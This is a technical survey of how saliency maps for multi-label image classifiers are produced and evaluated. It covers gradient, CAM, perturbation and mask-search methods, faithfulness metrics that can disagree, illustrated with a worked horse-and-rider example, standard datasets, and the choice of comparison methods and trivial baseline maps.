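# Evaluating saliency maps for multi-label image classifiers: comparison methods, metrics and faithfulness

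## Saliency maps when an image has several labels

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it mattered to a classifier's output for one label. Engineers use these maps to check what a neural network relies on, because they cannot tell this from its millions of weights. Researchers developed many of the methods for photographs with a single label, but many images have several. For example, a chest X-ray can show two diseases, a satellite image can show a forest and a town, and a photograph can show a horse and its rider. A classifier for such images has one output per label, and each output has its own map. Evaluators must therefore establish both whether a map reflects what the network did and whether it corresponds to its own label or to something else in the image.

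### One output for each label

Take the photograph of the horse and rider. For each label $c$ that it knows, a multi-label classifier computes a logit $z_c$, a raw score that can be any real number, and turns it into a probability with a sigmoid function:

$$p_c = \sigma(z_c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

The X-ray classifiers that Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, train have this form, with 14 logits and 14 sigmoids for 14 abnormalities. The probabilities need not add up to one. "Horse" and "person" can both stand at 0.95, and in a picture of an empty beach every label can be near zero. Training usually minimises binary cross-entropy, which scores each label as a separate yes-or-no decision:

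$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big[\,y_c\log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the number of labels, and $y_c$ is 1 if label $c$ applies to the image and 0 otherwise.

Single-label classifiers usually end in a softmax instead, $P_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, so one label's probability can rise only if another's falls. Suppose the horse's logit is 3, the rider's is 2, and all others are negligible. The sigmoids give 0.95 and 0.88, and the softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose painting out the rider then lowers the "person" logit to −3 and leaves the "horse" logit at 3. The horse's sigmoid output stays at 0.95, but its softmax output rises from 0.73 to almost 1, although the evidence for a horse hasn't changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw class score because a softmax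 probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall.

Sigmoids remove the competition between labels only at the last step. The logits for "horse" and "rider" come from the same hidden layers, and the network may have learned that a rider makes a horse more likely. David, Pedrini and Dias (2022) argue in *MinMax-CAM* that in an ideal classifier, with perfectly separated concepts and no false correlations, removing one object from the image should not change another object's score. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal by an unknown amount.

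A saliency map's *target label* is the label whose score the map is meant to explain. A *co-present label* is any other label that is true of the image. If an image contains a horse and a person, "horse" is the target label of the horse's map and "person" is a co-present label.

### How the main families make a map

The oldest family of saliency methods works backwards through the network. Simonyan and colleagues take the derivative of the target label's score with respect to every pixel and keep the largest absolute value across the colour channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. This takes one backward pass per label. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which sends the score itself back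 through the network. At each layer, LRP splits a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the label's score. The related method DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the image's score and the score of a reference image.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are coarse grids showing where in the image some visual pattern occurs. In the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) studied in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the label's score is a weighted sum of the feature maps, each first summed over all positions. Swapping the order of the two sums gives a map:

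$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at a position and $w_k^c$ its weight for label $c$. Leaving aside a bias term, the map adds up to the score, negative values included. The price is that CAM needs this particular architecture. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, drops the requirement by getting the weights from gradients:

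$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map, $S_c$ is again the label's raw score, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. On a CAM architecture, the $\alpha_k^c$ equal the CAM weights up to a constant, so the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map without its negative part. Selvaraju and colleagues discard that part because negative positions probably belong to other categories in the image. This loses information when an image has several labels. If the rider lowers the horse's score, the Grad-CAM map for "horse" will not show it. Some later papers, including *MinMax-CAM*, print the CAM formula with a ReLU that the original lacks, so two implementations under the same name can give different maps. Both methods produce coarse maps, typically on a 14 by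 14 grid that is then enlarged to the size of the image.

Perturbation methods change the image and watch the score. Occlusion covers one patch after another and gives each pixel the average fall in the target label's score over the patches that covered it. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from the superpixels left visible. The weights of that model are the map, and each class gets a model of its own. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplies the image $I$ by many random masks $M$ and scores a pixel $\lambda$ by the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

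$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

None of the three methods needs access to the inside of the network, but they take a lot of computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction from a large image network of the time. A multi-label classifier reduces the time per map somewhat, because it scores all labels at once for each masked image, so the same masked images can be used for every label's map.

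A further family searches for a good mask directly. For one image $x$ and one label, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use gradient descent to find a mask $m$ with values between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). They pose the search in two ways:

$$\min_m\ \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m)) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_m\ \lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

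$\Phi(x;m)$ is the masked image and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large masks. The left-hand version looks for the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse, and the right-hand version for the smallest region that keeps it high. The results can differ: if the horse's head or its legs alone would be enough for the network, the preserving mask can keep just the head, while the deleting mask has to remove both. Without constraints, the search also finds odd textures that fool the network, so Fong and Vedaldi penalise rough masks and jitter them slightly. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area in advance and looks for the highest-scoring mask of that size. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a preserving search gave visibly different masks for two classes in one photograph of an ice-cream sundae when only the target class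 changed. This was a single picture, and the scores were softmax probabilities, so the result does not carry over directly to sigmoid outputs.

Finally, a second network can learn to draw the masks. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains an explainer network against a frozen classifier; afterwards, one forward pass yields a mask for every label. The training loss favours masks that are small and smooth, that preserve enough of the image for the classifier to label it correctly, and that leave no evidence for any label in the rest of the image. For an image with both a horse and a rider, the classification part of this loss is computed on the two masks merged into one, so it does not penalise a "horse" mask that covers the rider. The explainer has to learn to separate the two largely from training images in which only one of them appears.

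### Why several labels make evaluation harder

In a photograph of one object, a saliency map that highlights whatever is in the foreground will look right even if it has nothing to do with the label. When the image has a second labelled object, comparing the maps for the two labels can reveal this problem. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a picture of a cat and a dog, where Guided Backpropagation, a sharpened version of the gradient map, produces nearly the same map for both animals. David and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in Grad-CAM and two of its successors, whose maps often extend beyond the target label's object onto objects with other labels.

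A map that spreads beyond the labelled object may still describe the network correctly. A *context cue* is evidence for a label that lies outside its object, and Petsiuk and colleagues give the examples of the road under a car and the grass around a cow. In a multi-label image, the cue can itself be a labelled object. David and colleagues note that dining tables and chairs often appear together, and a network may come to use one as evidence for the other. If two labels always appeared together, nothing in the training data would tie each label to its own object. So when the horse's map covers the rider, either the method has blurred the map or the network uses riders to recognise horses, and we can't tell which from the map alone. The second explanation is plausible, since *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019)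 traced a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations to Pascal VOC 2007, a standard multi-label test set. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* re-creates that analysis.

Labels also differ in area, most of all in satellite images, where there is no background and every pixel belongs to some kind of land. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe a scene with a large stretch of farmland and a small built-up area, two labels to which the classifier gave about equal scores. LRP distributes a total equal to the score, so the farmland's relevance was spread over more pixels and reached only 0.02 per pixel, against 0.18 for the built-up area. Large areas are also repetitive. When part of a field is removed, the rest still looks like a field, so the score for farmland falls slowly even if its map is right, while the score for a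 small built-up area drops quickly. A test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first therefore tends to make the maps of small labels look more faithful than those of large ones.

Saliency maps have no ground truth, because annotators can record where a horse is in an image but not which pixels the network used. Klotz and colleagues conclude that there is no direct notion of error for an explanation. Each metric therefore measures a substitute for error.

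### Faithfulness, localisation and usefulness

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have not agreed on what saliency maps are for. Distinguishing three properties removes much of the confusion. *Faithfulness* is how accurately a map represents what the model did, whether or not the model was right. *Localisation* is how well the map matches the annotated position of the target label's object. *Usefulness* is whether the map helps a person with some task, such as choosing the better of two classifiers. If a network recognises horses by the rider's helmet, a map that marks the helmet is faithful and localises badly, but it is very useful to the engineer who has to repair the network. A map that outlines the horse would localise well but mislead that engineer.

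Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness and usefulness separately for Guided Backpropagation, alone and combined with Grad-CAM. To measure faithfulness, they computed the rank correlation between each method's maps and occlusion maps over 2,510 images. The correlation was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation alone and 0.261 for the combination. To measure usefulness, they took images with exactly two labels and asked 43 crowd workers which of the two a map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone and 61% with the combination. The combination did better on both measures, but neither result is impressive in absolute terms. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the occlusion maps used for comparison are also saliency maps. Petsiuk and colleagues test faithfulness differently, by removing or restoring pixels in the order the map ranks them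 and recording the model's score.

Localisation can improve without direct evidence that faithfulness has improved. Faruqui and Dubey penalised their X-ray classifiers during training whenever the Grad-CAM map for an abnormality fell outside the boxes that radiologists had drawn for it. In one network, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625. Because they used Grad-CAM both in the training penalty and to measure the result, they do not treat the gain as direct evidence of causal faithfulness.

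### Datasets, and two meanings of "baseline"

The same few image collections appear throughout this literature. The sizes below come from David and colleagues for the photographs, Klotz and colleagues for the satellite images, and Faruqui and Dubey for the X-rays.

- Pascal VOC: everyday photographs with 20 object classes; the 2007 edition has 2,501 training, 2,510 validation and 4,952 test images.
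- COCO: photographs of objects in their usual surroundings, with 80 classes and outlines of the objects; the 2017 edition has 118,287 training and 5,000 validation images.
- BigEarthNet: 549,488 satellite images from ten European countries, with 19 classes of land use and land cover.
- DeepGlobe, in its multi-label version: small sections cut from 1,949 detailed satellite images of Thailand, Indonesia and India, with labels taken from pixel-level land-cover maps.
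- VinDr-CXR: 15,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' boxes for 14 abnormalities.

Papers that use these collections give the word "baseline" two unrelated meanings. When Zhou and colleagues report that their networks outperform the baseline approaches, they mean rival methods. When Klotz and colleagues warn about the choice of baseline, they mean the value that replaces the pixels an occlusion test removes, which is often zero, or black. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, uses a variant of the second meaning, in which the baseline is the reference image where Integrated Gradients starts its path to the real one. "The ranking depends on the baseline" could therefore refer to the rival methods or to the colour of a patch. The unambiguous terms are *comparison method*, for another explanation method against which a method is ranked, and *fill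 value*, for whatever replaces removed pixels, such as black, the mean colour, a blur or an invented background. In their deletion test, for example, Petsiuk and colleagues used LIME and Grad-CAM as comparison methods and a constant colour as the fill value.

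## Deciding what the map is supposed to show

An evaluator has to decide what a saliency map should show before choosing comparison methods or fill values. A map for "horse" could mark the pixels that are enough for the network to recognise a horse, or the pixels it cannot recognise one without, and these are often different. If a method is designed to find one set and the metric measures how well it finds the other, a low score is not evidence that the method is bad.

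### Five correct maps of one photograph

Imagine a photograph of two horses at a fence, with a rider on the left horse. Suppose that the network recognises horses by their heads, ignores their bodies, and treats riders and fences as weak evidence for a horse. Let $h_1$, $h_2$, $r$ and $f$ stand for the left head, the right head, the rider and the fence, each with the value 1 if it is visible and 0 if someone has painted it out. The network computes two logits:

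$$z_{\text{horse}} = -4 + 7\max(h_1,h_2) + r + f, \qquad z_{\text{person}} = -3 + 6r + f$$

This network is simpler than any real one, so we can work out the correct map for each goal. With everything visible, the "horse" logit is 5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.993. With everything painted out, the logit is −4 and the probability is 0.018. Because of the maximum, two visible heads add no more to the logit than one does.

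Suppose the map should show the *smallest region sufficient for the score*. The left head alone gives a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.953, which is 96% of the original, so a correct map marks only that head. The right head works equally well, so this goal has two correct maps. Fong and Vedaldi's preserving masks are meant to find such a region, as is ReX, the program that Kelly and Chockler (2025) use in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* to rank pixels by their estimated causal responsibility for a classification.

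Real networks often have several sufficient regions too. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) counts a region as sufficient if the network keeps at least 90% of its confidence when it is given only that region. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) applies the same threshold to 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a single-label collection, and divides each photograph into 49 patches. Its search found two or more minimal sufficient regions that shared at most one patch in about 30% of the photographs.

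Kelly and Chockler's basic definition of a sufficient region requires only that the network's top class stay the same. In one of their examples, the network's confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04 when it was given only the sufficient region for a washbasin. A multi-label classifier with separate sigmoids has no single top class, so "sufficient" has no clear meaning until the evaluator sets a minimum score for the target label.

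The *smallest region whose removal destroys the score* is larger. Painting out one head changes nothing, because the other still contributes 7. Painting out both lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.119, so the correct map marks both heads. Fong and Vedaldi use deleting masks to look for this region. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) shows the same difference in brain scans with several haemorrhages. The sufficient regions covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the regions that destroyed the score included at least part of every one. A doctor who took the sufficient map for a list of haemorrhages would miss some. A destroyed score need not be near zero. With all the haemorrhages in one scan masked, the classifier's output was still about 0.64, the same as for the mean image.

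If the map should show *all contributing evidence*, the rider and the fence belong on it as well. Deciding how much credit each region should get is harder. One option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a region's effect on the score over all the orders in which someone could uncover the regions. A head adds 7 if it appears before the other head and nothing if it appears after, so each head gets 3.5, while the rider and the fence get 1 each. These values add up to 9, the full rise in the score from −4 to 5. LRP also distributes the whole score. Stalder and colleagues want their explainer network to mark regions that are less important but still significant.

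Maps meant to show all the evidence tend to be incomplete. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses datasets built from logical rules, so it is known which inputs a correct classification needs. Every saliency method analysed in the paper missed some of this information in some scenarios. A complete map can also be very large. In Kelly and Chockler's experiments with ReX, a sufficient region covered about 4% of the image, but a region that was also necessary and reproduced the network's exact confidence covered about 53%. Some of the extra pixels lower the confidence. In the washbasin photograph, they reduced it from 0.76 to the original 0.6.

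A user may instead ask *what favours "horse" over "person"*. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

$$z_{\text{horse}} - z_{\text{person}} = -1 + 7\max(h_1,h_2) - 5r$$

The correct map leaves out the fence because it supports both labels equally. The rider was evidence for "horse" under the previous goal but now counts against it, so the map gives the rider a negative value and the heads positive ones. Elisha and colleagues experiment with Contrastive Grad-CAM, which produces maps for questions of this kind, such as why a network predicted "sports car" rather than "convertible". To test the maps, they remove the marked pixels in steps of 10% and average the gap between the two classes' softmax probabilities. In the horse scene both labels have a probability above 0.98, so neither was chosen over the other and the map can only show what separates them. The gap between the logits is also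 a better measure here than softmax probabilities, which the classifier never computes.

Finally, someone who wants to cut the horses out of the photograph needs *the horses' full extent*, from ears to hooves, without the rider or the fence. This map has to come from an annotator's outline, because the network's formula doesn't use the horses' bodies. Zhou and colleagues used CAM for a similar goal, locating objects with networks trained only on image labels. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports separate scores for localisation and faithfulness and does not treat them as interchangeable.

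The choice of goal can turn a ranking upside down. Stalder and colleagues compared six methods on Pascal VOC after merging the masks for all the labels in each image. One of their metrics was overlap with annotated outlines. Another, the saliency metric, rewards small masks that keep the classifier confident:

$$\mathrm{Sal}(m) = \log\big(\max(A(m),\,0.05)\big) - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}} p_c$$

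$A(m)$ is the mean value of the mask, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of labels in the image, and $p_c$ the probability of label $c$ on the masked image. Lower scores on the saliency metric are better. For both classifiers in the comparison, iGOS++, which searches for a mask for each image, ranked first on the saliency metric and last on overlap, while a method adapted from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal ranked the other way round. The annotators' outlines, which have perfect overlap, also scored worse than iGOS++ on the saliency metric (−0.98 against −1.88 for the first classifier).

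Stalder and colleagues point out that the saliency metric puts their explainer at a disadvantage, because they want the explainer to mark more than the most distinctive features. They still defend the set of metrics as a standardised way to assess methods with different goals. These metrics show how the methods behave, but they cannot establish which method is best, since a mask that is ideal for one metric can be mediocre on another.

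### The three parts of a faithfulness test

Even for a fixed goal, there is more than one way to test a map. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break a faithfulness test down into three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered versions of the input to set beside the original;
- the assessment, meaning which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour;
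- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons, $\omega$ is one comparison drawn from it, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. The explanation enters through $\nu$, $\ell$ or both.

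Three common tests fit this scheme. Let $s$ be the model's score, which for a multi-label classifier should be the score of the target label. Let $\phi$ be a map with one value per pixel, and let $R$ be the set of pixels the map marks, usually the $k$ with the highest values. The image $x^{R}$ keeps only the marked pixels of the input $x$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps only the rest.

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

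$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

*Infidelity* (INFD) measures how well the map's values predict the effect of random changes to the image. For a change $I$, the predicted drop in the score is $\phi^{\top}I$, the sum of the pixel changes weighted by the map's values. Infidelity is the mean squared error of these predictions, so lower values are better. *Sufficiency* (SUFF) is the score lost when only the marked pixels remain, so lower values are better. *Comprehensiveness* (COMP) is the score lost when the marked pixels are removed, so higher values are better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each use a single comparison. Both come from research on text, where an evaluator can delete a word, but in an image the evaluator has to fill the removed pixels with some value.

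Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. One is the insertion score of Petsiuk and colleagues, and the deletion score fits the same scheme. Another is *faithfulness correlation*, which removes random fixed-size sets of features and correlates the fall in the model's score with the sum of the map's values over the removed features.

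In the horse scene, changing only the comparisons can reverse the ranking of two maps, even when the assessment and the aggregation stay the same. The Shapley map assigns values of (3.5, 3.5, 1, 1) to the left head, the right head, the rider and the fence, in that order. A second map, (0, 0, 1, 1), marks no part of a horse. If faithfulness correlation removes one region at a time, the logit falls by 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Shapley map then has a correlation of −1, the worst possible, and the second map has a perfect +1. If the test removes two regions at a time, the only large fall occurs when both heads are removed together, and the correlations become 0.66 for the Shapley map and −0.66 for the second map.

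### Two tests, opposite rankings

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests *rank-non-equivalent* if there is a model score, an input and a pair of explanations for which one test scores the first explanation as more faithful and the other test scores the second as more faithful. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, as we can see by comparing a map that marks only the left head with a map that marks only the fence:

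| Map | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left head | 0.993 − 0.953 ≈ 0.04 | 0.993 − 0.993 = 0 |
| Fence | 0.993 − 0.047 ≈ 0.95 | 0.993 − 0.982 ≈ 0.01 |

The left head does much better than the fence on sufficiency, but the fence does slightly better on comprehensiveness because, when the left head is removed, the right one makes up for it.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which three tests each rank a different map first. A model has four features and scores 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. When only two features are present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Infidelity uses single-feature removals, and the other two tests use each map's two highest-ranked features.

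| Map | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **20 − 7 = 13** | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | **20 − 1 = 19** |

The map (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero. For the map (2, 4, 3, 1), the squared errors are 100, 1, 1 and 0, which average to an infidelity of 25.5. But features 1 and 2 are nearly useless without the others, so (12, 3, 2, 1) has the worst sufficiency. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the reversals do not depend on unusual behavior in the network.

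### Is faithfulness one property?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified requirement. A faithful explanation is accurate, but an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a claim. A mark on the left head could mean that the head is sufficient for the score, that it is necessary, or that it contributed 3.5 to the logit. We can't tell which is meant from the map alone, so we have to decide based on the map's purpose. The horse scene is good evidence for this view because we know the network's exact formula, so measurement error can't explain why sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the head and the fence in opposite orders.

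Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete". They studied text classifiers in which one component selects some words and a second component classifies the text from those words alone. Under the usual definition, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the second component saw nothing else. But the first component could have made the decision itself and passed it to the second through the positions of the selected words. They therefore trained another model to predict the decision from the positions alone. On news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% by chance. This does not prove that the classifiers used the positions, but the usual definition of faithfulness would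 allow it.

To fix this, they require an explanation to be accurate in the sense its readers will take it. That sense depends on what readers use the explanation for. One use they discuss is disputing a decision, for instance by complaining that the model wrongly ignored part of the input. A sufficient map that marks only the left horse would invite this complaint about the right horse, although the network would have recognised that horse just as well.

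Knowing what a map will be used for does not always settle what it should show. Shanklin and colleagues examine credit denials in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The notices exist partly to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, which counts against the Shapley ranking. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone works badly when either of two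 factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. The same problem arises with the two horses' heads.

The opposing view is that faithfulness is one quantity and that some metrics measure it badly. The best argument for it is that the network performed only one computation. In the horse scene, four of the five correct maps follow from the same two formulas, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness could be partial measurements of one underlying fact. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, likewise describe faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process, and ask for a graded measure of it in place of a yes-or-no verdict. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* combines two of the goals in a single objective for a region $S$:

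$$\Delta(S) = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

$\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ is the distance between the model's output for the region alone and its output for the full image. $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ is the distance between the model's output without the region and its output with every feature replaced. If $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1, a region with a value close to zero is both nearly sufficient and nearly necessary. In the horse scene, the two heads together come close to this.

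Some metrics are flawed regardless of what the map is supposed to show. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes metrics that fail to distinguish real saliency methods from a random selection of pixels. The paper attributes one such failure to out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike those the model learned from. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) found another flaw in tests that keep the top-ranked pixels and grey out the rest. They took a picture of a bird, for which the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, and searched for a mask that would support "frog". As they restored the top-ranked pixels to a grey image, the probability of "frog" averaged 0.71. The positions of the grey pixels can themselves act as a signal, so a high score on such a test does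 not prove that the visible pixels caused the original prediction.

Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for a bound on both sides. If $p$ is the network's probability for a label on the full image and $g$ the average probability over the partly restored images, then a method is $\alpha$-complete and $\beta$-sound if

$$\alpha\,p \;\le\; g \;\le\; \frac{p}{\beta}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as close to 1 as possible. The usual tests check only the left-hand inequality. The "frog" mask violates the right-hand one. Gupta and colleagues developed the definition for single-label classifiers and left the multi-label case to future work.

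The limited capacity of a map is a problem for the idea of a single quantity. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves observe that an explanation is an approximation and therefore loses information. The four regions of the horse scene can be visible or hidden in 16 combinations, but the map has only four numbers. No four numbers can reproduce all 16 scores by addition, because the effect of one head depends on the other. Someone therefore has to decide which scores the map should reproduce accurately. Combining the goals in one formula still requires this decision, because someone has to choose $\alpha$.

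The first view is more convincing about the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the second about metrics that cannot detect a random map. If two tests would still disagree when both ran perfectly, they are testing different claims, and more careful measurement will not reconcile them. If a better fill value or more samples would remove the disagreement, the measurement is at fault. Some cases are hard to classify. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of fill value can be part of the claim in one setting and a technical detail in another.

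### Which tests suit which goal

A test can be used for a goal only if a map that meets the goal scores better on it than a map of similar size that does not. When the goal is to show all contributing evidence, one test is not enough. If the test removes two regions at a time, a map that marks only the two heads gets the same faithfulness correlation as the Shapley map, 0.66. To detect the missing evidence, the evaluator also has to change the unmarked regions and check whether the classifier's score changes. Sharing a goal is not enough to make two methods comparable, because they may still differ in the layers they use, their training and their computing time.

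| Goal | Admissible tests | Unsuitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest region sufficient for the score | Sufficiency or insertion score, for maps of equal size | Comprehensiveness, because the unmarked horse keeps the score high |
| Smallest region whose removal destroys the score | Comprehensiveness or deletion score, with enough area to cover both heads | Any test that removes one region at a time, because losing one head has no effect |
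| All contributing evidence | Faithfulness correlation with several regions removed together, plus changes to the unmarked regions | The saliency metric that Stalder and colleagues use, because it penalises large masks |
| What favours "horse" over "person" | Change in the gap between the two logits as the marked regions disappear | Any test that uses only the "horse" score, because it gives credit for the fence and the rider |
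| The horses' full extent | Overlap with annotated outlines, which measures localisation | All removal tests, because the horses' bodies do not affect the score |

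## Choosing comparison methods and giving them an equal set-up

After deciding what the maps should show, the evaluator picks methods that share this goal and gives them an equal set-up, because differences in set-up alone can determine which method comes first.

### Which maps to compare

A sensible starting point is one strong method from each family that pursues the goal, for example one that sends gradients or relevance backwards, one relative of CAM, one perturbation method and one mask search. Adding more methods from the same family helps less than their number suggests. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh) tests five relatives of CAM on photographs of birds and cars. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Grad-CAM and its variant XGrad-CAM got the same scores to two decimals on all four measures, so beating both is in effect beating one method. If the new method modifies an older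 one, the comparison should include the older one too, because only the difference between them shows what the modification adds.

The comparison also needs *trivial maps*, which do not depend on the model. They show how much of a score a method could get without explaining anything.

| Trivial map | What a good score for it would mean |
|---|---|
| Random values | The metric hardly depends on which pixels a map marks |
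| Empty (all zeros) | The metric rewards small maps |
| All ones | The metric rewards large maps |
| Blob in the centre | The labelled objects are mostly in the middle of the picture |
| Edge detector | Outlines in the picture are enough, whatever the network used |

Random maps should have the same resolution as the real ones, since removing scattered pixels damages an image differently from removing a few large patches. For the edge detector, *Feature salience* (2026) applies a Laplace filter to each colour channel and compares the result with the maps of five saliency methods. A Laplace filter responds to abrupt changes in brightness. Stalder and colleagues include masks made entirely of 0, 0.5 or 1, and their all-ones mask overlaps with annotated outlines better than Grad-CAM does.

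Leaving out trivial maps can hide a serious failure. In *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023) tested maps of chest X-rays in groups of four. All four maps in a group were for the same abnormality, but only one came from an X-ray that showed it. The score was the share of the group's total saliency in that one map. Grad-CAM scored 0.14, 0.16 and 0.19 on the three X-ray collections, each time below the 0.25 that an all-ones map would score. The published table includes no trivial map, so readers have to work out this comparison themselves.

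### The layer a map explains

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the calculation from that layer to the score. A gradient map traces the whole network, which is harder. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters. They split the network into $f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}(f_{\text{pre}}(x))$ and treated $f_{\text{pre}}$ as preprocessing, so that any method could explain $f_{\text{explain}}$ alone. They then ran every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the coarser maps to image size by bilinear interpolation.

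Their main score comes from the *grid pointing game*. The evaluator puts four images of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, using only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for the class in cell $i$ is the share of the map's positive saliency that falls in that cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p\in \text{cell } j} A^+(p)}$$

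Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive saliency of pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1 and an all-ones map 0.25.

Two of the gradient methods were Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. When applied at the input, both put positive saliency outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it, but at the last layer they localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage over them therefore comes from the layer it uses.

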